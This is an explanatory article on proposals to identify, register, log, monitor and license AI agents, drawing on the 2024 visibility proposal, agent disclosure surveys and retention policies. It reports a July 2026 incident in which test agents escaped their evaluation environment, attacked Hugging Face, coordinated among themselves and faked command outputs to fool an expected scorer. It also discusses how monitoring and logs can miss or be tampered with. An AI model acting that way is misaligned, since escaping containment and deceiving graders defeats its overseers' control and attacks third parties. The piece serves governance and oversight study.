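# Proposals to register, log and license AI agents

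## What AI agents are, who runs them, and what registration, logging and licensing mean

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting in the world with little human supervision. It may book travel, edit files, run code or place orders. Many agents are built by people who did not develop the underlying models, and a shop or regulator that encounters one online often cannot tell which agent it is or who is responsible for it. In response, researchers and lawmakers have proposed marks that identify an agent, registers, stored logs of activity, live monitoring, duties to report incidents, and licences for highly autonomous uses.

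The idea of a machine that pursues goals is old. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024) attributes the recent excitement about agents to progress in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Kolt describes a shift from models that produce content to agents that plan and carry out complex tasks, and compares the older models to copilots and the agents to autopilots.

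### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own only returns text. If someone asks it for the cheapest direct train to Lyon on Friday, it might guess at the fare or suggest trying the railway's website, but the person has to act on the answer.

Now a programmer writes a short program around the same model, without retraining it. The program sends the model the goal, a list of permitted commands (open a page, click, type, pay) and the contents of the page open in a browser. The model returns one command. The program carries it out, adds the new page to a running record, and calls the model again with the longer record. This loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit. If the program can also use a payment card, one turn of the loop can buy a ticket.

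The general term for such a program is scaffolding, meaning software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to plan and act. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AutoGPT, in which a language model takes a broad goal and produces, in turn, some reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action. The paper does not count a model on its own as an agent, and it treats agency as a matter of degree. Agency increases as a system has more direct effect on the world, works towards more distant goals and needs less instruction about how to reach them.

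Small edits to the scaffolding can change how much a person supervises an agent. One line of code can make the program ask the user before each payment, and deleting that line lets it pay without asking, even though the model, card and task are unchanged. Hadfield (2026) notes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that agents available in mid-2025, such as OpenAI's browser agent Operator, needed the user to enter a name and card details to buy something. AI companies aim to eliminate that kind of involvement. Once they do, sellers will have no dependable way to find the person behind an order, which is a problem if someone wants to sue.

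Any rule about agents has to set a cutoff somewhere on this scale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of prominent agents, required systems to be capable of at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and to have write access to a computer, among other criteria. The systems that qualified include workflow software from Salesforce and SAP as well as better-known consumer products.

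### The chain of parties

Suppose a small travel firm offers the ticket-buying agent to its customers. The model developer trained the model, and the agent builder wrote the scaffolding. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls this builder a downstream developer, meaning anyone who modifies another party's model through further training, scaffolding or other techniques. The travel firm is the deployer, which runs the agent and offers it to users. The user asks for the ticket and is usually also the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The railway's booking site and the card company are tool providers, outside services that the agent uses. A compute provider supplies the machines.

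Chan and colleagues point out that the deployer generally has access to all of the agent's outputs and could store every input, though it may choose not to out of respect for users' privacy. The railway, by contrast, sees only the requests that reach its own site.

One company may fill several roles. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffolding of its ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. HubSpot, a business-software company, runs its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and lets each customer configure them from templates. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product that neither side fully controls, because HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and the customer cannot inspect the model. A hobbyist who connects AutoGPT to a model at home is builder, deployer and user at once.

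### Why rules for model developers reach only part of the chain

Governments have mostly started with the companies that train the largest models. A Hoover Institution paper describes a United States executive order of June 2026 that sets up a voluntary framework for frontier labs to share models with federal evaluators. By its own terms, the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. Williams and colleagues think it is sensible to begin with the largest developers because they generally have the money and staff to take effective measures.

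The travel firm is not one of those companies, and many other firms are like it. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets them adapt OpenAI's models, grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 late that year, according to figures collected by Williams and colleagues. Individuals also build agents, since doing so takes far less capital than training a model.

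Thresholds based on computing power do not measure what these builders add. Williams and colleagues cite a study of cheap ways to improve finished models, including scaffolding and tool use. Most of these techniques raised benchmark scores more than using five times the training compute would have. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) observe in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* that a company can also deliberately stay under a threshold by developing several smaller models and combining their outputs.

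Duties on three companies would still affect most of the prominent products, because almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. A developer that serves its model over the internet can restrict what builders do with it, but has little such control over an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Even a developer with full control of its model may not know who is using an agent that someone else built on it.

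Williams and colleagues want rules that require model developers to reduce the risks of later modification, and that place direct duties on downstream builders only where those builders can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. They concede that in early 2025 they found surprisingly few verifiable cases of concrete harm from downstream modification, possibly because a causal link is hard to prove.

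Testing before release has a related weakness. An evaluator can measure how a model answers dangerous questions or performs in a trial environment, but cannot know that a travel firm will later give the agent a payment card, or that a customer's prompt will tell it to buy without asking. Chan and colleagues stress that two instances, or running copies, of the same system can have different tools and behave differently because of their prompts. An agent may also start other agents to do parts of its task, and Chan and colleagues know of no method for determining when it has done so.

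Testing the whole agent helps, and OpenAI did this for ChatGPT Agent, whose set-up it controls. A platform where thousands of customers assemble their own agents has no single finished agent to test. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may give regulators and buyers false assurance. Some of the information has to come from agents already in use.

### What each kind of rule demands

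The proposals differ in what they ask for, when they apply and what powers they give.

| Measure | What it demands | When it applies | What it lets an authority do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | An entry in a register for the agent or its provider, with set details | Before or at the start of use, with updates | Find the responsible party and, if the law allows, suspend or cancel the entry |
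| Activity log | A stored record of inputs and actions | Throughout use, for reading later | Reconstruct events and check accounts of them |
| Real-time monitoring | Checks on activity as it happens | During use | Require the checks and penalise their absence; the deployer normally does the stopping |
| Incident report | An account of a harmful or dangerous event | After the event | Investigate, warn others and notice patterns |
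| Licence | Permission, usually after meeting set criteria | Before the activity begins | Refuse, attach conditions or withdraw permission |

Registration is the hardest of these terms to define. Hadfield uses it to mean that a government agency must know about a person or thing before it can lawfully take part in a market, as with companies, cars and pesticides. Registering need not involve passing a test. But she would also legally require anyone dealing with an agent to check that its registration is valid, so that cancelling the registration would cut the agent off from its customers. She calls this an "off-switch". Such a register would work much like a licence, except that it would exclude agents after misconduct rather than before they enter the market. The effect of a registration bill therefore depends largely on whether the authority may refuse or cancel an entry, and on what grounds.

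A register also has to be linked to what agents do. If the railway receives a thousand fraudulent bookings, a list of registered agents helps only if the bookings carry an agent identifier, a mark that shows an agent was involved and may show which one. Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs to provide information about agents while they are running. Logs can matter most when nobody was watching at the time, as when OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

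Guha and colleagues are sceptical about licensing because it needs a dedicated agency, clear eligibility criteria and standards for testing before release. These would take months if not years to set up, and the burden would fall hardest on small builders. Their longer paper, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), adds that registration would run into problems of volume, evasion and coordination between agencies. They were writing about AI in general. Agents probably make the volume problem worse, because a firm can start thousands of instances and shut them down on the same day. How much this matters depends on whether the register lists instances, products or firms.

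They rate incident reporting highest of the options they compare, because it takes relatively few technical and institutional resources and regulators have experience with it from medicines and cybersecurity. They see light registration of models as a complement, since it shows which other models might share a fault. With agents, somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to an agent before it can be reported, and that may not happen without identifiers or logs.

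### How little outsiders know about deployed agents

Researchers at Cambridge, MIT, Harvard and other universities compile the AI Agent Index, the best public evidence on what companies disclose about their agents. The latest edition covers 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five work mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and 13 are platforms for automating business tasks.

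Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates that AI research tools had found. To qualify, a product had to act with some autonomy, be open to the public, be usable without software-engineering skills and serve general purposes. It also had to meet at least one measure of significance, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. The researchers did not test the agents' behaviour. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries. Of the 30, 23% responded in some form and only four sent substantive comments.

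Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries across the sample. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them. The share missing was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found nothing on third-party testing for 23 agents. Only four products (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a system card for the agent itself and not just the model. A system card is the document in which a developer reports tests and risks. According to the AI Agent Index website, only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy disclose any safety evaluation of the agent.

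Other entries concern whether people can recognise these agents in use and monitor them. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Seven publish stable technical details that let a website verify their traffic, while six send traffic that looks like it comes from an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests cryptographically, which lets a site check where they came from. Twelve give users no view of the agent's usage, or only notify them when they reach a limit.

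An earlier edition had similar results. Kolt, who co-led the project, reported in AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) that it covered 67 agents. Fewer than a fifth of their developers had published a formal safety policy, and fewer than a tenth had reported any external safety evaluation. The two sets of figures do not show a trend, because the researchers changed the entry criteria and the fields between editions.

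A blank in the Index means that the researchers found nothing public. The company may have run the tests and kept the results private, or the researchers may have missed documents in languages other than English and Mandarin. This limits what the numbers show about safety much more than what they show about disclosure, because a regulator or customer searching the same public sources would find the same gaps. The selection of agents is a bigger limitation, because the Index leaves out specialised agents, agents that companies use only internally, and products too small to meet its significance criteria. It would not include the travel firm's ticket-buying agent or an agent that a hobbyist runs at home.

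## The 2024 proposal for identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs

The AI Agent Index covers what companies publish about their agents, so it cannot show what a particular agent did on a given day, or for whom. In 2024, Chan and colleagues assessed how identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs could provide what they call visibility, meaning knowledge of who uses agents, where, why and how.

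Chan and colleagues start from five risks, each of which grows when no person checks an agent's steps, because the agent can then do many consequential things before anyone notices. One is malicious use, since an agent that could plan and run scientific experiments might let people without training develop chemical or biological weapons. Another is overreliance. People and institutions may hand agents high-stakes work, such as dealing with the legal system, because human lawyers have become slow and expensive by comparison. They may then miss the agent's mistakes. A third risk is harm that is delayed and diffuse. Chan and colleagues imagine a company telling an agent to keep hiring whoever will contribute most over the long term. If the agent is biased, nobody can see this from a single rejection, and the worst effects may appear only when someone looks at many companies' hiring together.

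The other two risks involve multiple agents. Agents that react to one another can fall into destabilising loops, as automated traders did in the "flash crash" of 2010, and agents built on the same model can share the same faults. An agent can also start further agents, called sub-agents. Each of these can malfunction or come under attack, and stopping the original agent may not stop them.

Chan and colleagues describe versions of the three measures that range from light to intrusive. They leave open how far the law should require them, and do not ask governments to impose them straight away. They call for more research on whether the measures would work and what harm they might do. They concentrate on agents that a deployer runs for others, and count a company that serves the underlying model as a deployer. Such companies could attach identifiers, monitor agents and keep logs without new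 access. Agents that people run on their own machines would need other arrangements.

### Identifiers and agent cards

A watermark is a hidden signal in an AI-generated picture or text. An agent identifier extends the idea to an AI agent's actions, such as a payment or a request to a website. The designer of an identifier has to make three choices.

The first is which outputs carry the identifier. The technique depends on the output's format. A picture can carry a watermark, while a request to a bank's software can carry a header, a line of data sent with the request. Watermarks are often easy for an adversary to remove. The need for an identifier also depends on the output's importance. A purchase might always need one, while a request for computing power might need one only above a certain size.

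Another design choice is who can see an agent's identifier. For a payment, that could be the bank, the recipient, the company that operates the bank's software interface, or some combination of them. Other agents may also need to see it for anyone to notice problems that arise between agents.

The designer also has to decide how specific the identifier is. An identifier that shows only that some agent was involved is enough to warn people that they are not dealing with a human, or to count the agents working in a high-risk field. One that points to a particular instance of an agent helps far more in an investigation. A unique identifier is of little use if anyone can copy it, so Chan and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods like those that prove which software a computer is running.

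An identifier can also link to an agent card, which contains further information about the agent. The paper's list of possible contents has three parts.

| Part of the card | Possible contents |
| --- | --- |
| The underlying system | Test results on autonomy, range of abilities and dangerous capabilities; past incidents; the models and components it depends on |
| The instance | Whether a user or another agent started it; the goal the user set and the goal it appears to pursue; its tools, permissions and lifetime; the sector it works in; how many people it can affect and how badly; how easily a human can oversee it |
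| The people and firms involved | The user, the developers, the compute provider, the tool providers, and any humans the agent has dealt with |

A full card would be expensive to compile and intrusive, particularly the last row, so Chan and colleagues would require more of it only for riskier activities.

The proposal illustrates the use of identifiers with an agent that emails people about a bogus investment fund and collects their money through a bank. If victims complain to a regulator and the payments carry an identifier, the regulator can look up the matching card, find the deployer, and ask it to investigate the agent or shut it down.

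A fraudster could use an agent without an identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks could refuse requests from agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer, but they concede that such an agent could instead use the bank's website the way a person does. Identifiers are therefore more likely to help identify a careless fraudster, or an honest user whose agent has gone wrong, than someone who deliberately avoids them.

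Businesses have since asked for something similar for their own use. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that a company first needs an inventory of its agents, showing who owns each one, where it runs and whether it is active. They also wanted agent cards, similar to nutrition labels, with evidence that each agent can access only the data and tools it needs. These would help the company's executives and security staff. The regulator in the scam case needs a card that people outside the company can consult, which the company has less reason to provide.

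### Real-time monitoring

Chan and colleagues expect software to do most of the real-time monitoring, because agents are too fast and too numerous for people to monitor. The software has to decide immediately whether to flag something, which limits what it can catch. It works best when checking for breaches of clear rules, such as using a tool without permission, leaking confidential data or exceeding a usage cap. It can also flag unusual behaviour.

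Real-time monitoring could also flag an agent that has gained a lot of influence, for example by making a very large payment, using a great deal of computing power or running many sub-agents. None of these is harmful in itself, but a failure by such an agent would do more damage. The deployer could pause the agent until the user confirms the action, much as a bank freezes an account when it suspects fraud. The user could ask for a human to review the decision.

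Some problems arise only from the combined behaviour of several agents. A sales agent that raises its price by two per cent has done nothing wrong, but if the agents of five competing shops keep raising their prices together, they may be colluding. Thousands of agents moving money rapidly between accounts could crash a market or overload the servers, even though one agent doing so may be harmless. A monitor could use identifiers to see which agents are dealing with each other, and flag them when a measure of their joint behaviour, such as the correlation between their price changes, passes a threshold.

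Chan and colleagues stress that monitoring does not require anyone to collect or store logs. They compare it to a messaging app that uses a filter to delete harmful messages immediately, without storing everyone's chats. At the time, some cloud providers already offered language models with abuse monitoring but no logging to business customers worried about their trade secrets, although Google's version did keep logs for 72 hours.

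This separation holds for any rule that software can apply to one action at a time. It holds less well for collusion, because a monitor that compares price changes has to store earlier prices. A short list of numbers might be enough, without a record of what the agents read and wrote. But if the warning sign is in the content of many requests, someone has to keep those requests for a while. Anthropic and OpenAI both ran into this difficulty in 2026.

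In the scam case, monitoring might catch the agent exceeding its payment limit or moving money out of an account minutes after it arrives. The emails are harder to catch because a message promoting a fake fund can read much like one promoting a real fund, and the software has to classify it before any victim has complained.

### Activity logs

Activity logs let people later investigate questions that nobody thought to ask when the agent acted. The least detailed logs hold summaries, a sample of the agent's behaviour, or only its more significant actions. The most detailed record everything, which Chan and colleagues think a regulator might require in a high-risk setting. Deployers could also keep separate logs of the agent's tool use, its written reasoning and its changes to its own memory, since different readers need different parts. More detail makes a log more useful, but also makes it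 more expensive to keep and analyse and reveals more about the user.

Deployers and tool providers would each keep logs. If an agent makes a payment, the deployer's logs can show how it came to do so, while the bank, as the tool provider, may be better placed to see the effects. Tool providers also have their own reason to keep logs, since studying them can help prevent abuse.

By this stage of the scam case, the regulator knows which agent took the money and who deployed it, but not who is to blame. The user may have told the agent to invent a fund. Alternatively, the user may run a real fund, and the agent made up its past returns to win more customers. An outsider may also have hijacked the agent by planting instructions in an email it read. All of these could leave the same payments in the bank's log. To tell them apart, the regulator needs a log from the deployer that includes the user's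 instructions and the text the agent read, probably in full rather than as summaries.

Some logs have to be kept for a long time. The hiring agent's bias, for example, may take years to become apparent, and by then the company may have shut the agent down and started a new one with the same instructions and memory. Chan and colleagues point out that an investigator might then have to combine the two logs and treat the second agent as a continuation of the first.

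*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats two of the 2024 measures as foundational for firms whose agents work together: logs of the whole chain of actions, including messages between agents, and identifiers that distinguish one instance from another. It also recommends that the parties agree in advance who will be accountable, rather than depend on finding a single culprit afterwards. That seems wise, because the regulator's search depends heavily on the log being complete and genuine. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

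### The privacy objection

If a person has an agent handle their email, shopping, travel and medical appointments, a full record of the agent's activity is nearly a full record of the person. Chan and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and add that agents may be easier to monitor than people because an agent's activity passes through a deployer. To learn as much about someone who doesn't use an agent, a government might have to go separately to their bank, doctor and airline.

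Data protection law may also restrict the logs. An agent card may identify the user, and a log may count as personal data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example when the agent can access files containing people's details. Those people may be colleagues or customers of the user who never chose to deal with an agent.

Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could use this information for excessive or unjustified surveillance of personal activities. This risk is hard to prevent through design, because a government could trace a protest organiser with the same log that helps a regulator trace a fraudster.

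Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments should support agent identifiers and work with developers to analyse agents' behaviour, which may involve the agents' logs. The obstacles they list include users' privacy, the question of who pays, and commercial secrecy. For example, figures on which industries use AI, and for what, could reveal gaps in the market to competitors. They also warn that information about incidents can help people who want to cause more of them.

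### The replies and today's retention terms

Chan and colleagues propose limits on data collection and access. Collection should be proportionate to the risk of the agent's activity or of the field it works in. Access can vary in detail, from totals only, to individual records with users' identities removed, to records that identify users. It can also vary in quantity, from every record, to those that match an approved search, to particular records requested for a compelling reason. Each party should get the minimum it needs for a legitimate purpose, and an independent adjudicator might have to approve requests about named users. There is a precedent for collecting identifiable records in high-volume activities. The United States regulator of futures markets collects personal information on traders above a certain size so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers.

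These tiers fit the scam case fairly well. A regulator watching for new kinds of fraud could work from totals. Once it has complaints and an identifier, it could request one user's records and give its reasons. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) divides access by role instead. The person affected would see only the action that involved them, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the remedy. A victim could find out whom to pursue without learning anything about the other victims.

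De-identification looks like the weakest of the replies. A log of train bookings without the traveller's name still shows a home station, dates and hotels, which may be enough to identify the traveller. Totals protect people better, especially with differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what published figures can reveal about any one person, but they cannot show who ran a scam. All the tiers control access to records that somebody already holds, and many business customers do not want their model provider to hold any such records.

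By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days when other companies' software calls its models. Approved customers can have zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request, with exceptions such as images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic has similar arrangements, but keeps the results of its automated safety checks and may store content to comply with the law or combat misuse. If the travel firm from the previous section had such an arrangement, its model provider would generally have no conversation to show a regulator, and the only full record would be whatever the firm had chosen to keep.

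Since June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required the company to keep prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's stated reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be undetectable from any single request. This is a problem for the idea that monitoring needs no storage, because a filter that discards each request after checking it will miss an attack spread over several hundred.

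Several of Anthropic's safeguards resemble the 2024 tiers. By default, its staff cannot read stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. Retention also rises with risk, but Anthropic measures risk by the model's capability, not the task. An agent that books trains falls under the same rule as one that tests network security if both use the same covered model.

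Business customers objected, and both companies came up with ways to look for patterns without holding readable data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in August. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Software searches it for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details were not yet public.

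Anthropic followed on 1 September. Its version stores the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls, and eligible customers could have zero retention on the Fable 5 and 5.1 models until the system was ready (Anthropic, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026). It entered public beta in November (Kovacs, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, 2026). The June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use these models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

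Both systems resemble another safeguard that Chan and colleagues mention, in which users or their representatives control the data and decide how others may use it. This works well when the customer is the victim. Anthropic cites cases in which attackers stole business customers' login details, and a bank in that position would have good reason to read its alerts and hand over its logs.

This arrangement works much less well when the customer is the suspect. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic's alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them, so the customer must find staff to handle them. If the firm behind the bogus fund were such a customer, it would receive the warning about its own scam and control the evidence. OpenAI would at least learn what type of activity was involved and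 could act against the account, but it would see the content only if the firm chose to share it. The regulator would have to get the log from the suspect or make do with the bank's records. Both companies restrict these arrangements to eligible customers, which should keep out many fraudsters, though probably not an established firm that turns dishonest.

Thirty days of logs is far too short a record to reveal a bias that emerges slowly in the hiring agent's decisions, and with zero retention the provider has nothing to examine. An employer that wanted to check its agent's decisions over several years would have to keep the log itself, and an employer with something to hide would have little reason to keep one.

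### How Kolt takes up the proposal

Kolt was one of the 2024 paper's twelve authors, so his *Governing AI Agents* develops the proposal and is not an independent endorsement of it. His three principles for governing agents are visibility, liability and inclusivity, meaning that agents should serve interests beyond those of a single user. He recommends identifiers and logs, and uses a blunter term for monitoring, "real-time surveillance". He also proposes giving outside auditors more access to the underlying models, including their code and training data.

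Kolt draws on the economics of principal-agent problems, which studies what can go wrong when one party acts for another and knows more than the other does. Employers deal with this through supervision and performance reviews, and shareholders through audits. AI agents are easier to monitor than human ones in one respect, because their designers can make them record their activities automatically, including the intermediate steps of their reasoning. Kolt cautions that this written reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. So if the scam agent's log described the fund as genuine, that would be weak evidence that the agent had not set out to deceive anyone.

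Kolt is more doubtful about monitoring. Agents are expensive to monitor because of their speed and scale, and some of their tasks, such as making business decisions for an online shop, are hard to judge even with full visibility. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they could fail in the same ways, and their presence may lead people to rely more heavily on the agents being monitored. Kolt also notes that monitoring identifies problems without penalising or preventing them. The 2024 version goes slightly further, since a deployer may block or pause an action, but penalties would still require a separate mechanism.

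Kolt would place liability on whoever was best able to prevent the harm and has the resources to remedy it, judged partly by what they could know about the agent. He warns against simply copying the traditional law of agency, in which a principal's responsibility depends on how much control they have over the agent. Under that rule, a company could reduce its liability by controlling its agents less.

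Logs could create the same incentive. If a log can be used to prove a case against a deployer, and the deployer faces no penalty for not having one, zero retention becomes attractive for reasons unrelated to customers' privacy. Chan and colleagues suggest that the law could take compliance with visibility measures into account in assigning liability. That would help, although they suggest it only for users who deploy their own agents.

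## What logs established after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

The scam in the 2024 proposal involves one agent, one deployer and one bank. The real attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved several hundred agents, and investigators had to work out whose they were and why they had attacked. For several days Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but did not know who was behind it. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know that its agents had attacked anyone.

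### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI's test agents

Hugging Face shut the attackers out on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 recorded events, which the company used AI agents to analyse in hours instead of the usual days. The analysis showed which credentials the attackers had touched and which of their actions were decoys, but not which model was behind the attack, or even whether it was a company's hosted model or an open-weight one.

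On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, it discovered its connection to the attack through a separate investigation. An alert on 19 July led its security staff to agents that were misusing OpenAI's research systems. The agents had stored files in an outside account, and on 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack. It had also found the same outside account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own evidence.

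OpenAI announced on 21 July that two of its models were responsible. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI later described as a research prototype it had never intended to release. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can exploit given flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in an environment that was supposed to isolate the models, with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities.

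The attribution came from matching two credentials, an account and a server name across two companies' records. Hugging Face learned more about the attack itself from some of the agents' own logs, which it was lucky to get. While fighting off the agents, its staff retrieved these logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over. Hugging Face checked them against its own platform's logs. The resulting timeline is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

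### What METR found in OpenAI's records

OpenAI then let two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at its offices between late July and mid-August. It gave them 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised on an internal server, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's summary had described a single agent. Hundreds of agents that share tools and stolen credentials may well look like one attacker to the victim.

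The transcripts also changed the account of the motive. Hugging Face had inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's July announcement gave the same explanation. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Many had tasks impossible to solve in the intended way, and had already found the answers by a forbidden route. They believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject those answers, but OpenAI ran no such check.

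METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, and about 60 as motivated mainly by the scorer. METR had no time to inspect these classifications closely and thinks the two motives often overlapped. The evidence that agents were interested in the scorer is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was their main motive.

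METR's first draft relied on a much poorer sample of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR tested the sample's coverage by taking random messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. It found the author of only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and put the coverage at roughly 30%. It then provided about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for the board's address. With these added, METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to a probable author. METR could run this check only because it had the board's contents as well as the transcripts, and an investigator who receives only the logs a company has selected cannot measure what is missing this way.

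METR estimates that even the final set captured only a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest was lost when an agent's working environment reset to an earlier state, and some transcripts ended early. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, and OpenAI said it did not have enough time or computing power to reconstruct this. METR estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

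Some of the records were also false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had faked the result of a command as practice for deceiving the scorer. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious fakes, but it could not rule out better ones. OpenAI's report states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both accounts can be true only if those logs are a different record from the transcripts that METR received.

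OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. METR could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it noted any important removals there. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. However, it acknowledges that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editing decisions.

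### What an investigation has to explain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, sets out what investigators should look for after an agent causes harm. (Ezell and Chan also worked on the 2024 proposal.) It divides causes into three kinds. System factors are choices in the agent's design and development, contextual factors are the circumstances in which it acts, and cognitive errors are mistakes such as misunderstanding information or making a bad decision. Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they result from the other two kinds of factor. If a malicious web page hijacks an agent, for example, the page is a contextual factor and the agent's poor filtering of what it reads is a system factor. Fixing either might prevent another hijacking.

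The framework calls for activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Applied to the break-in, it gives roughly the following.

| Class of cause | Likely causes in this case | Information needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System factors | Training that rewarded agents for probing their surroundings; reduced safeguards | Training records, system documentation and access to the model |
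| Contextual factors | Impossible tasks; a server that all the agents could use; requests from other agents | Logs of the instructions and messages each agent received; details of its tools |
| Cognitive errors | The false belief that a scorer would read the transcripts | Logs that include the agent's written reasoning |

The evidence on context is good. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Only OpenAI has provided evidence on training. Its staff reviewed past training and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for breaking out of bounds, and that such probing had increased during one training run that led to the prototype. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's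 remedies would work. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

Public incident databases hold far less information than the logs. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has a short AI-generated summary of the attack. It would help someone count attacks of this type, but not explain how one happened. Ezell and his co-authors point out that existing reporting relies largely on public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning.

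METR could explain the agents' motives because the agents wrote openly about them in their reasoning. Later models may write down less of their reasoning, or learn to control what it shows. Investigators of a similar attack might then still have a list of the agents' commands, but much less evidence of what the agents were trying to achieve.

### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect whether anyone has changed a record. Usually, each record has a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the record's contents and the previous record's hash.

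Suppose the ticket-buying agent makes three payments. This toy formula multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the payment, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder. The first record has no previous fingerprint, so the formula uses zero.

| Record | Payment | Calculation before dividing by 97 | Fingerprint (remainder) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | €89 | 31 × 0 + 89 = 89 | 89 |
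| 2 | €120 | 31 × 89 + 120 = 2,879 | 66 |
| 3 | €35 | 31 × 66 + 35 = 2,081 | 44 |

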